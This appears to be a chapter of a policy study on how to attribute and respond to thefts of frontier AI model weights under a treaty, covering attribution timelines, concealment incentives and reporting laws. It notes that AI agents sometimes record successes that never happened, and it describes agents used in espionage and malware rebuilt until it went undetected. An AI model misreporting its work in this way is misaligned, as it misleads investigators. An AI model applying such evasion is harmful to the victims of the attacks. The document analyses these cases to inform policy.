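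The confession settled who was responsible because it was against OpenAI's interest and matched evidence the victim already held. A confession without matching evidence would be less convincing, since a criminal group might claim a famous theft for publicity and a company might take the blame for its government. Examiners should ask anyone who confesses for details that the victim has not published.

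### Anthropic's accusation against a Chinese state group

Eight months earlier, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (13 November 2025), Anthropic had assessed "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind an operation the company detected in mid-September. The attackers had used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

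Anthropic's full report described the attack in stages but gave no evidence for naming China. The attackers' tools were little help in identifying them, because they were mostly free programs that any hacker could use. Jacob Klein, who led the company's threat intelligence team, gave CyberScoop some of the reasons in *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state operations, and the targets suited the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared inactive on a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

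Critics objected to how little Anthropic had released. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as internet addresses that other defenders can look for. A consultant quoted by The Stack said it lacked even an "attribution hint". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research laboratories. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted more detail, mainly about what the AI had done and how reliably.

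Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use Claude, an American model whose developer was likely to catch them. Saade suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. This is possible, but the attackers may also have used Claude because it was good at the work. The choice would also fit someone impersonating Chinese hackers.

An outsider could not reach high confidence from what Anthropic published. The working hours and the holiday are easy to imitate, the choice of targets would suit several governments, and the overlap with earlier operations is persuasive only to someone who can inspect it. Even so, Anthropic may well be right, and its access to the attackers' accounts gave it evidence that few others had. Under a treaty, a company's "high confidence" should prompt an examination of the evidence, and an independent panel should still have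 to reach its own grade.

### What AI agents change about the evidence

The operators' office hours were visible in the 2025 campaign because people still had to approve the main steps. An agent that runs for days without approval would not reveal such hours, and it can write in any language and coding style it is told to use. Malware is also becoming less useful for linking one operation to another. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking operator whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect the malware, then rebuilt it until they could not. Anthropic found the operation consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operator had still used a recognisable handle, "JackPoterz", so human carelessness can still leave evidence.

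A skilled attack is weaker evidence of state involvement than it used to be. The same report describes a political activist, criminals and a state espionage operator who each ran campaigns against many victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have needed many skilled people. Anthropic concluded that sophistication no longer reliably indicated who was responsible.

Agents can also produce misleading evidence without anyone intending a false flag. Models sometimes invent results, so their notes may record successes that never happened. Rob T. Lee of the training organisation SANS, who co-wrote a review of the Hugging Face incident, described more than 17,000 events mixed with the agents' monologues and with test code that looked like real hacking tools. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not tell the test code from real tools. Investigators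 trying to identify who was responsible need independent records to support what an agent wrote about its purpose or employer.

Agents often keep unusually full records. Hugging Face recovered many of the actions in its timeline from logs that the agents had left on the outside system. If attackers use a commercial model, its provider may also have their instructions, payment details and connection times. These could be better evidence of who the operator is than anything on the victim's network, but no provider will have them if the attackers run a model themselves. International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) reports that Google's researchers have found hackers linked to China installing AI models on cloud networks they had broken into, which makes their activity harder to detect.

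A treaty could require AI providers to preserve the relevant account records as soon as an examiner finds a probable loss. It should also let examiners inspect those records directly, because the provider might be the victim, a competitor of the victim or, as in July 2026, the source of the attack. Examiners will need their own AI system to read the records. When Hugging Face first submitted its attack logs to commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so it had to use GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own machines.

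## How long attribution takes

A government can be fairly sure within weeks who carried out an intrusion and still wait months before accusing anyone. A trigger that requires an accusation has to allow for both delays, and faster investigations can shorten only the first.

### Four intervals

The time between a break-in and a joint accusation divides into four intervals:

- entry to discovery, while nobody knows the intruder is there
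- discovery to private judgement, while investigators work out who it was
- private judgement to public naming, while a government decides whether and when to accuse anyone
- one government's naming to a joint statement, while other governments examine the evidence and agree on wording

These intervals can differ widely in length, as they did in the SolarWinds operation. By September 2019, intruders had broken into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software many firms and government agencies use to manage their networks. The security firm FireEye uncovered the operation about 15 months later, and it became public on 13 December 2020. Four US agencies described it as "likely Russian in origin" 23 days later, on 5 January 2021. The White House formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and imposed sanctions on 15 April, after another 100 days, during which a new president had taken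 office. Britain also named the Russian service on 15 April, so the fourth interval was zero. Allies often agree on their wording before any of them makes a public statement, so the time they spend doing so becomes part of the third interval.

The first interval, from intrusion to discovery, can easily be the longest. Hackers entered two databases at the US Office of Personnel Management, which held records on more than 22 million people, in May and October 2014. According to Defense One (2017), the office discovered the first intrusion in May 2015, after about twelve months, and the second in April 2015, after about six.

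### From disclosure to a formal accusation

The table below shows the time from the day an attack became public, or the day it happened if the victim noticed at once, to the first formal accusation by a government. It leaves out the first interval.

| Attack | Start of count | Formal accusation | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange | 29 Oct 2026 | US blames North Korea, 31 Oct 2026 | 2 |
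| Bybit, another exchange | 21 Feb 2025 | US blames North Korea, 26 Feb 2025 | 5 |
| Sony Pictures, a film studio | 24 Nov 2014 | US blames North Korea, 19 Dec 2014 | 25 |
| Viasat, a satellite internet network | 24 Feb 2022 | EU, UK and US blame Russia, 10 May 2022 | 75 |
| SolarWinds | 13 Dec 2020 | US and UK blame Russia, 15 Apr 2021 | 123 |
| Microsoft Exchange, email server software | 2 Mar 2021 | US and allies blame China, 19 July 2021 | 139 |
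| DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange | 31 May 2024 | US and Japan blame North Korea, 23 Dec 2024 | 206 |
| WannaCry, ransomware that spread worldwide | 12 May 2017 | US and allies blame North Korea, 19 Dec 2017 | 221 |
| NotPetya, destructive malware | 27 June 2017 | UK and US blame Russia, 15 Feb 2018 | 233 |
| Olympic Destroyer | 9 Feb 2018 | US and UK blame Russia, 19 Oct 2020 | 983 |
| US Office of Personnel Management | 4 June 2015 | None | – |

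The median for the ten cases with an accusation is 131 days, but the times range from two days to more than two and a half years, so the median is a poor forecast for any one case. The median is 25 days for the five cases blamed on North Korea and 139 days for the other five.

The FBI blamed North Korea for the $6.3 billion Binance theft two days after it happened, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* (2026). It could make the accusation quickly partly because cryptocurrency transactions appear on public ledgers, where investigators could follow the money. The FBI also tied the theft to a group it already knew, TraderTraitor, which it had blamed for the Bybit theft. It had an immediate reason to name the group, since it wanted other exchanges to block the group's addresses.

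The FBI blamed North Korea's TraderTraitor before there was a complete account of the break-in. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reported that Binance was still finding "additional points of breach" that weekend, and that the attackers' tools had destroyed some traces. The US Secret Service said it had begun working with the industry within minutes of the attack to freeze the money, well before the accusation.

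Attribution can still be slow when stolen money leaves a visible trail. The same group stole $308 million from DMM Bitcoin in May 2024, according to The Record's *FBI attributes largest crypto hack of 2024 to North Korea’s TraderTraitor*, but the FBI (2024) and its American and Japanese partners did not jointly accuse it until nearly seven months later. A theft of model weights leaves no public ledger, so the two-day and five-day cases in the table are the least useful guides to how long attributing one would take.

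The last row depends on what counts as formal attribution. Three weeks after the personnel office disclosed its breach, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect. William Barr, then attorney general, included the breach in a list of Chinese thefts in a 2020 speech about a different case. The US government never issued a dedicated statement, brought an indictment or imposed sanctions over it. A treaty that requires a state to have been "publicly named" should specify whether a remark in a speech is enough.

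### How much of the delay is technical

Press leaks and tentative official statements indicate roughly when governments privately reached a judgement. In the table below, the SolarWinds figure comes from the agencies' January statement and the others from Washington Post reports. Agencies may have reached their judgements earlier than these dates.

| Attack | Days to a private judgement, at the latest | Days to formal accusation | Difference |
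|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Destroyer | 15 | 983 | 968 |
| SolarWinds | 23 | 123 | 100 |
| Viasat | 28 | 75 | 47 |
| WannaCry | 33 | 221 | 188 |
| NotPetya | About 5 months | 233 | At least 77 |

In four of the five cases, US officials had a suspect within five weeks. Politics doesn't account for all the remaining time, because some of these judgements were tentative. The National Security Agency reportedly had only moderate confidence in June 2017 that North Korea was behind WannaCry, and the agencies went no further than "likely" in their January 2021 statement on SolarWinds. Investigators probably spent part of the later months improving the evidence. For NotPetya, the CIA had reportedly reached high confidence by November 2017, so the last 77 days or more are harder to explain by a need for better evidence.

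The clearest example of political delay is a case in which almost nothing remained to investigate. On 13 April 2018, Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its network. They also found a receipt for a taxi from the Russian service's barracks to the Moscow airport. The Dutch government announced all this on 4 October, 174 days later. Counting from public disclosure would put the delay at zero days, because the announcement was the first disclosure. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) points out that because nothing had leaked, the government could choose when to make the announcement and coordinate with other countries.

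### Why governments wait

Egloff and Smeets treat public attribution as a means to an end. A government may want to set a norm, deter the attacker, force it to rebuild its tools, warn other potential victims, build a coalition, or show that its intelligence agencies deserve their budgets. If an accusation would serve none of these purposes, the government may see no reason to make one, however good the evidence.

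A government also has reasons to delay an accusation. Making it may reveal how the government knows and alert the intruder, who may then disappear, so agencies often prefer to learn what they can first. Prosecutors may worry about prejudicing a trial. Diplomats may want to use the accusation as leverage before a summit, or delay it to avoid disrupting the talks.

Joint statements take longer to prepare. Egloff and Smeets note that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have streamlined the process. The European Union is slower. The German research institute SWP (2021) reviewed the EU's responses to five cases and found that attribution took a long time and relied on intelligence from NATO partners. The EU imposed its first sanctions over WannaCry on 30 July 2020, 954 days after the American accusation. It sanctioned particular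 people and organisations but did not formally hold a state responsible.

An accusation can also become weaker as more governments join it. On the day the United States attributed the Microsoft Exchange attacks to hackers working for China's security ministry, the EU said only that the activity had come from Chinese territory. The EU's wording would probably not have satisfied a treaty that required a joint finding of state responsibility.

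Some of the delay may come from the agencies involved rather than from technical or diplomatic obstacles. In *Strategic Publicity?*, Lee (2021) studied the US government's public attributions to other states from 2010 to 2020. Relations with the accused state, domestic politics and earlier accusations by private companies had no systematic effect on when the government made these attributions, but two case studies suggested that factors specific to each agency affected the timing. I therefore doubt that Washington named North Korea quickly just because it had little to lose diplomatically. The finding is also mildly encouraging for treaty drafters, because a treaty can set a deadline for an agency's procedures more easily than it can change a government's interests.

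### The cases missing from the table

Ten of the table's eleven cases are included because a government decided to accuse somebody. This selection effect means the table can show how long governments took when they did name a culprit, but not how likely they are to name one.

Nobody can properly count the attacks that governments never attributed, but adding five comparable ones would raise the median time to attribution from 131 days to 221. If there were eleven, the median attack would have led to no accusation.

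*Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) examines 164 official accusations: 109 by the United States, 32 by Germany, 17 by Australia and 6 by Japan. Only a few included a level of confidence. A trigger that requires "high confidence" would therefore need more than governments normally publish.

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research database, covers many more attacks. Its *Attribution Tracker* shows that most attributions come within four months of the start of an attack, although some take 50 months or longer. That seems faster than the table, even though EuRepoC starts counting earlier, but the figure includes reports by security companies and attackers' own claims of responsibility, which a spy service that has stolen weights is unlikely to make. EuRepoC notes that official and legal attributions take longer.

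EuRepoC also reports that attribution is getting faster on average. Some of this could be an illusion, because the average already includes the 2025 attacks that were attributed quickly but not any that will be attributed in, say, 2029. EuRepoC acknowledges that late attributions can still change the figures.

The repository's publications differ on how many attacks are attributed. According to the tracker, the vast majority eventually get an attribution of some kind. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) describes a pattern in which most incidents remain unattributed. It concentrates on attacks in the EU in 2025, many of them only months old when it was written, which may explain part of the difference. Ransomware criminals usually identify themselves to demand payment, but a group was publicly named in only 23 of 41 ransomware attacks in the EU, and most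 of the attributions did not include a country.

The same review gives a recent example of a slow official accusation. Hackers broke into Germany's air traffic control company in August 2024, and media reports soon pointed to Russia, but the German government did not formally blame a Russian state-sponsored group until December 2025, about 16 months later.

It is hard to say whether governments would be more or less willing to name a thief who stole model weights. Egloff and Smeets consider ordinary espionage a poor subject for public accusations because most states do it, and industrial espionage a better one because many governments want to discourage it. Stealing weights from a company could be either, depending on whether the thief wants them for intelligence work or to help its own industry.

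### How soon a thief could use the model

On 27 July 2026, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its hardware requirements are a useful benchmark for what a thief would need. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, or AI chips, so most people who can download the model cannot run it properly. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour, 64 chips would cost about $6,100 a day. Most individuals could not afford that, but a state or a successful criminal group easily could.

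Kimi K3 can run on less hardware than recommended. The chip maker AMD tested it on eight of its own chips, enough to hold the 1.56-terabyte file, although AMD was not aiming for top speed. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), which gives instructions for running the model with free software, lists a setup with two servers, which would normally hold 16 chips in total. The instructions are dated 27 July, the day the weights came out.

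AMD and vLLM had prepared before the release, but a thief may have to work out the model's design and write the software to run it. Stealing the developer's own software along with the weights would remove most of that work. After Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, an independent programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop within about a week, but Meta had published code showing how the model worked. There is no public record of how long it takes to set up a stolen frontier model. A capable state could plausibly do it in a few days to a few weeks, and it could have the chips ready before the theft.

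The following hypothetical timeline assumes that the intruder finishes copying the weights 40 days after breaking in and needs two weeks to get the model running. It puts discovery on day 122, Mandiant's median for espionage, and bases the later intervals roughly on SolarWinds.

| Event | Days after entry |
|---|---|
| The last of the weights leave | 40 |
| The thief has the model running | 54 |
| The custodian discovers the intrusion | 122 |
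| A government reaches a private judgement | 152 |
| The government names the thief | 252 |

In this example the thief uses the model for 198 days before the accusation. If setup took three months, the thief would still use it for over 120 days. Even if the government named the thief two days after discovery, as in the Binance case, the model would already have been running for 70 days. The accusation would come before the model was running only if the custodian caught the theft almost immediately or the thief had great difficulty with the setup.

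The stolen model might no longer be exceptional by the time of the accusation. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best openly published models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to Commey. In the example, the accusation comes 212 days (about seven months) after the last weights leave. If a treaty covers only models clearly more capable than anything openly published, the stolen model could fall outside the treaty before anyone names the thief. The institute's comparison concerns hacking ability and rests partly on a small number of tests, so the lag may differ in other fields. Counted from the theft, the lag would also be longer for a model stolen before its release.

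### What AI can speed up

AI can shorten the time investigators spend reading records. Hugging Face reconstructed its July 2026 intrusion in hours instead of the usual days, though Commey notes that nobody has reported a controlled comparison with other methods. AI's effect on the total delay is also limited by how much of that delay is technical. If AI had cut the 23 days between the disclosure of SolarWinds and the agencies' tentative judgement to three, and nothing else had changed, the formal accusation would have come after 103 days instead of 123.

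Similarly, Anthropic said it spent ten days mapping the 2025 Chinese espionage campaign, but it made its accusation public only about two months after detecting the campaign.

AI cannot recover logs that a company has deleted or make a foreign court hand over a rented server. A review group appointed by President Barack Obama found in 2013 that foreign requests for evidence held in the United States took about ten months on average. AI also does not remove a government's reasons for protecting an informant or waiting for an ally. It could add work, because examiners would have to check its conclusions before relying on them to accuse a state.

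Shortening the first interval, between theft and detection, could save the most time. Google's logs had recorded Linwei Ding's uploads for 19 months before anyone examined them, and software that reads every record as it arrives might have flagged them much sooner. If such software had detected the SolarWinds intruders even three months earlier, it would have saved more time than identifying them instantly after the disclosure.

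## Why victims and accused states may hide or deny a theft

Most of the delays in the previous section are measured from the day an attack became public. A theft of weights may never become public, because only the thief and perhaps the custodian know about it. The custodian often has good reasons to say nothing, and its government may share them. A state accused of the theft will almost always deny it.

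### What a company loses by admitting a theft

A developer's customers pay for a model they cannot get elsewhere, and many hand over confidential files to use it. After a theft, they may wonder whether the intruder took those files too. If somebody uses the stolen copy in an attack, the people harmed may sue the developer for careless security and cite its own announcement of the theft as evidence. Government agencies that buy AI for sensitive work may suspend their contracts until the company shows that the intruder is gone.

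The trigger itself could give victims another reason to hide a theft. The agreed response might sensibly halt the custodian's training until an examiner approves its security, since a thief who still has access could take the next model as well. But a company that reported promptly would then have to stop work while its competitors carried on, a delay it could avoid by keeping quiet.

Managers tend to withhold the more serious cyberattacks, according to *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018). The study compared attacks that listed companies had disclosed with attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Disclosed attacks were associated with a fall of about 0.7 percent in the company's share value, and withheld attacks with a fall of about 3.6 percent in the month of discovery. The study also estimated that managers disclose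 an attack once investors already see about a 40 percent chance that it happened, when withholding it does less to protect the share price.

Investors may also have been punishing the concealment itself. If that explained the whole difference, a company would lose 0.7 percent by disclosing an attack and 3.6 percent if it was caught hiding the attack. On share price alone, it would then do better to stay silent whenever the chance of discovery was below 0.7 / 3.6, or about 19 percent. If severity explained the whole difference, a serious attack would cost 3.6 percent however the news came out, and the company would do better to stay silent unless discovery was certain.

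These figures are at best a rough guide for a theft of weights. The study could not include undiscovered attacks, and few of the companies in it are likely to have lost anything as central to their business as a frontier model is to its developer.

### OpenAI's 2023 breach

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest work, and stole details of how the company designed its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). Executives told the staff and the board that April, but decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked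 its internal messaging system*.

The public learned of the 2023 OpenAI breach on 4 July 2024, about 15 months after the staff did. Two people familiar with the breach had told The New York Times about it, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*.

No weights left the company, so a trigger would not have covered this intrusion, and the decision to stay quiet was defensible. But the executives based that decision on their own attribution. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security and did not tell the agencies best placed to check. If a treaty required companies to report only thefts by states, a custodian could, in good faith, keep a case from examiners in the same way.

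After the breach, an employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote to the board that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for leaking other information. He called the dismissal political, and the company denied that his security concerns had led to it. Whoever is right, employees elsewhere may have concluded that raising such concerns is risky, and outsiders have few ways to learn of a hidden theft except through employees.

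### Why the victim's government may prefer silence

A government may delay an accusation to protect an informant or avoid alerting the thief, and for the same reasons it may not announce the theft at all.

A government may also hide a theft in the hope of exploiting what it knows. In 1981 France gave the United States documents from a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, that described a large Soviet programme for stealing Western technology. The United States did not expose the programme. Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on the response, later wrote that the CIA arranged for Soviet collectors to obtain flawed designs and defective computer chips. People still argue about how much damage this did. A government that discovered a theft of weights might likewise stay silent so that it could feed the thief a sabotaged update or watch what the thief did with the model.

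Publicity also creates pressure to retaliate. A president who announces that a rival has stolen the country's most powerful model will have to say how the country will respond. Sanctions may hurt its own economy, and a cyberattack on the thief's data centres could provoke a more serious conflict. Doing nothing would look weak, and a president can avoid that immediate political damage by keeping the theft secret.

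Finally, the government may want to protect its country's lead, or the appearance of one. If it admits the theft, allies may doubt that it can guard the secrets they share with it. Other parties to the treaty will want to know what the stolen model can do, which is awkward to answer if the model is unreleased and the military has plans for it. The government might therefore press the developer to stay silent, so a treaty that relies on governments to pass on companies' reports gives each government a veto over the trigger.

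### When a victim exaggerates or invents a theft

Developers may instead be tempted to claim a theft without good evidence if the response falls mainly on the accused. If a confirmed theft cut the accused country off from advanced chips, for example, a developer whose foreign competitor was catching up could gain a great deal from an accusation. Even without that incentive, the developer might find theft a more comfortable explanation than the competitor's skill. A company could also report mere access to its weights as a probable loss to win government help or stricter export controls.

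An accuser may sincerely believe a false charge, as Sionic AI seems to have done with Upstage until it rechecked its own statistics. Governments also make such mistakes, and sometimes act on them before anyone has checked. On 4 August 1964, American warships in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats, two days after a real one. Within three days, Congress authorised President Lyndon Johnson to use force. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later concluded that the second attack never happened and that the agency had presented its intercepts selectively to support the story.

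Penalties for false claims help only if examiners can detect them. Let G be what the accuser gains if examiners believe a false claim, F what it loses if they expose the claim, and q the chance that they do. The lie pays when

(1 − q) × G > q × F

If examiners expose nine in ten false claims, a penalty of more than one-ninth of the gain is enough to deter a lie. If they expose only one in ten, the penalty must exceed nine times the gain, which no government is likely to accept. Requiring accusers to open the custodian's records is therefore worthwhile. A real victim would find this unpleasant but bearable, while someone inventing a theft would have to forge logs that matched hashes deposited months earlier.

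### What the law makes a victim report

California and New York have passed laws on serious incidents at frontier developers, but neither covers a quiet theft of weights. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident". Unauthorized access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The deadline shortens to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if it already qualifies as a critical safety incident. SB 53 would therefore not require a developer to report that a spy service had copied its model and run it in private.

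The narrowness seems deliberate. An analysis for the California Legislature lists an amendment to the bill that limited certain categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

New York's law changed in a similar way. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explained that, in the version the governor signed in December 2025, a compromise or release of weights could count as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording would have suited an emergency trigger fairly well. The governor had also negotiated amendments, which lawmakers introduced on 6 January 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same condition about death or bodily injury as California's law. From 1 January 2027, developers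 will have 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it has.

Both laws also forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that said nothing about a stolen model would probably not break this rule, but one that publicly denied the theft might. An examiner could therefore ask the company directly and treat "no comment" as a reason to look further.

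The European Union's rule is wider and applies even if no one is hurt. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI) gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". They must report even if they only suspect a breach "with reasonable likelihood". They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

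A developer reluctant to report a theft could still argue that the code doesn't require it. The code covers breaches that a model's "involvement" led to, and a lawyer might argue that a stolen model was the object of the breach, not its cause. The code also gives priority to the definitions in the EU's AI Act, which defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to. Since the code mentions exfiltration by name, the more natural reading is that it covers theft, but treaty drafters could easily avoid the ambiguity.

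The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act against them since 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

American securities law matters more now that more frontier developers have gone public. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, and SpaceX, which also develops AI models, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. Vaquill AI's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure (Item 1.05 8-K)* describes this rule as still in force in 2026.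 The theft of a company's best model would surely be material, but the deadline starts only when the company itself decides that it is, and the filing need only cover the main facts and the likely effect on the business.

The US attorney general can postpone the filing if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. According to Crowell & Moring's *FBI Offers Pathway to Request Delay of SEC Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures*, the first delay can last up to 30 days, and extensions for national security can bring the total to 120. AT&T used the provision in 2024, after hackers copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers, and announced the theft 84 days after learning of it. ComplianceHub.Wiki calls AT&T the only company publicly known to have used the delay. The theft of a frontier model is the sort of case in which an attorney general would grant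 a delay, and a capable thief could have the model running long before the delay ended.

| Rule | Does a quiet theft of weights count? | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, unless it causes death or injury | 15 days from discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, unless it causes death or injury | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
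| EU code of practice | Yes, on the natural reading | 5 days from awareness | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| US securities rule | Yes, if the company judges it material | 4 business days from that judgement, unless postponed | The public |

Little of this information would reach another country in time to be useful. California may share reports with the federal government and its own agencies, but its law does not mention foreign governments. New York may send them to "other governmental entities", which could include foreign governments, but it does not have to send them to anyone. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests. Under the EU code, an American developer would have to inform European officials directly and could withhold details only where EU law required it, so an American secrecy order could make it impossible for the company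 to obey both. A securities filing is public, so the thief could read it too, but it may contain too little for another government to act on. None of the four rules requires anyone to notify the parties to a treaty, so the treaty would need its own reporting requirement.

Fines will do little to make companies obey such a duty. A purely self-interested company reports a theft when it would lose less by admitting it than the cost of exposure multiplied by the chance of exposure. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion expects an admission to cost it 0.7 percent of its value, or $3.5 billion, and puts the chance of exposure at 20 percent. Reporting pays only if exposure would cost more than $17.5 billion, and the fine for a first violation in either state would account for at most $1 million of that.

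Lowering A is probably more promising. A treaty could let a custodian that reports within a few days continue training under supervision, and could bar courts from treating the report as proof of negligence. It could also raise p by protecting employees who go directly to an examiner. SB 53 already protects some staff who contact the state attorney general or federal authorities, but only if they reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee who knew of a stolen model but could not yet point to such a danger might hesitate to rely on this protection.

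### Why an accused state denies almost everything

An accused state that admits the theft faces the treaty's penalties and possible claims from other victims, and it exposes the unit that did the hacking. In some cases the admission could itself create legal responsibility, because Article 11 makes a state responsible for conduct it adopts as its own. A leader who praised the thieves on television could turn a crime by private citizens into a breach of the treaty by the state.

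A denial has almost no cost, and for that reason it is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose examiners think there is a 60 percent chance that a state is guilty, that a guilty state would deny it 98 percent of the time and that an innocent one always would. After the denial, the chance of guilt is

0.6 × 0.98 / (0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4) ≈ 59.5 percent

Officials who deny a theft may also not know the truth. In March 2025 the US Department of Justice charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, and two Chinese police officers. Prosecutors alleged that i-Soon sometimes worked on orders from China's security services and sometimes broke into systems on its own initiative, then tried to sell what it found. They said its customers included at least 43 bureaus of the security and police ministries. If a contractor like this stole a model in the hope of selling it, a foreign ministry could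 truthfully say that the state had not ordered the theft, and a different ministry might buy the copy a month later.

An innocent state has a harder problem, because it cannot prove that it does not have a file, and no government will open every intelligence building to foreign inspectors. Upstage cleared itself by producing its training history, but that showed only where one model came from, and could not have ruled out a stolen model elsewhere. In December 2002 Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages, saying it had no banned weapons. The United States dismissed it as incomplete and invaded three months later. American inspectors then found no stockpiles. Iraq had deceived earlier inspectors, so the suspicion was understandable, but examiners should be slow to treat a failure to prove innocence as a sign of guilt.

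### China's answers to two American accusations

The US accused six Chinese companies in an advisory on distillation on 8 September 2026. China's foreign ministry had rejected the claims by the following afternoon, when *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (China Daily, 2026) reported spokeswoman Mao Ning's response. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) quotes the ministry as calling the claims "unfounded accusations and smears". Nobody could have examined six companies' records in a day, so the denial is better understood as a position than as the result of an inquiry.

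The commerce ministry issued a more substantial statement, also on 9 September. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The rest of the statement mostly defended distillation. The spokesperson said it was a common and neutral technique that American companies also used, and that some had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson accused Washington of using the issue to suppress competitors and protect its monopoly in computing power, and said China was willing to discuss AI on equal terms but would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

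Xinhua's account includes no response to the allegations about proxy services, or to the claim that the Chinese government was probably aware of the companies' actions. The statement combines "we did not do this" with "everyone does this", and examiners would need to separate the two. The second argument has some merit for distillation, which is often legitimate, but it would be much weaker for stolen weights because no developer considers it normal to copy a competitor's private files. A state accused of that would probably deny the facts outright or say that espionage is not illegal.

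China's response to the Volt Typhoon accusations changed over time. In May 2023, Microsoft, the United States and its Five Eyes allies said that a Chinese state-sponsored group of that name had broken into American infrastructure networks. The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called this a "collective disinformation campaign". In April 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, a government body, published a report blaming a ransomware gang. It said American agencies had invented the link to China to win more money from Congress. In a third report, in October 2024, the centre accused the United States of hacking other countries and disguising the operations as someone else's.

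The claim about the ransomware gang is the most useful of these to an examiner because they can test it by comparing the gang's tools and servers with those in the American evidence. The counter-accusation is harder to deal with. It had some basis, because leaked CIA documents had already shown that the agency had software for disguising who wrote its malware, but that software is not evidence of who broke into these networks. A treaty panel could open a separate case for a counter-accusation, so that an accused state could not delay the original case by making one.

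China may have been more forthcoming in private. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a secret meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, but the American officials present took them as an admission and a warning. China has not publicly admitted to the intrusions.

### When silence suits both sides

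Austin Carson, a political scientist, argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rivals sometimes hide the same facts from everyone else because publicity would make a conflict harder to contain. One of his main cases is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft from November 1950, flying planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American intelligence heard them speaking Russian on the radio. The US government also kept the secret, although it could have won a propaganda victory by revealing it.

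Carson argues that leaders on both sides feared public knowledge would produce demands for a wider war that they might be unable to resist. By hiding its part in the war, each government also showed the other that it wanted to keep the war limited. They did not need to negotiate this, because each could see that the other knew and was saying nothing.

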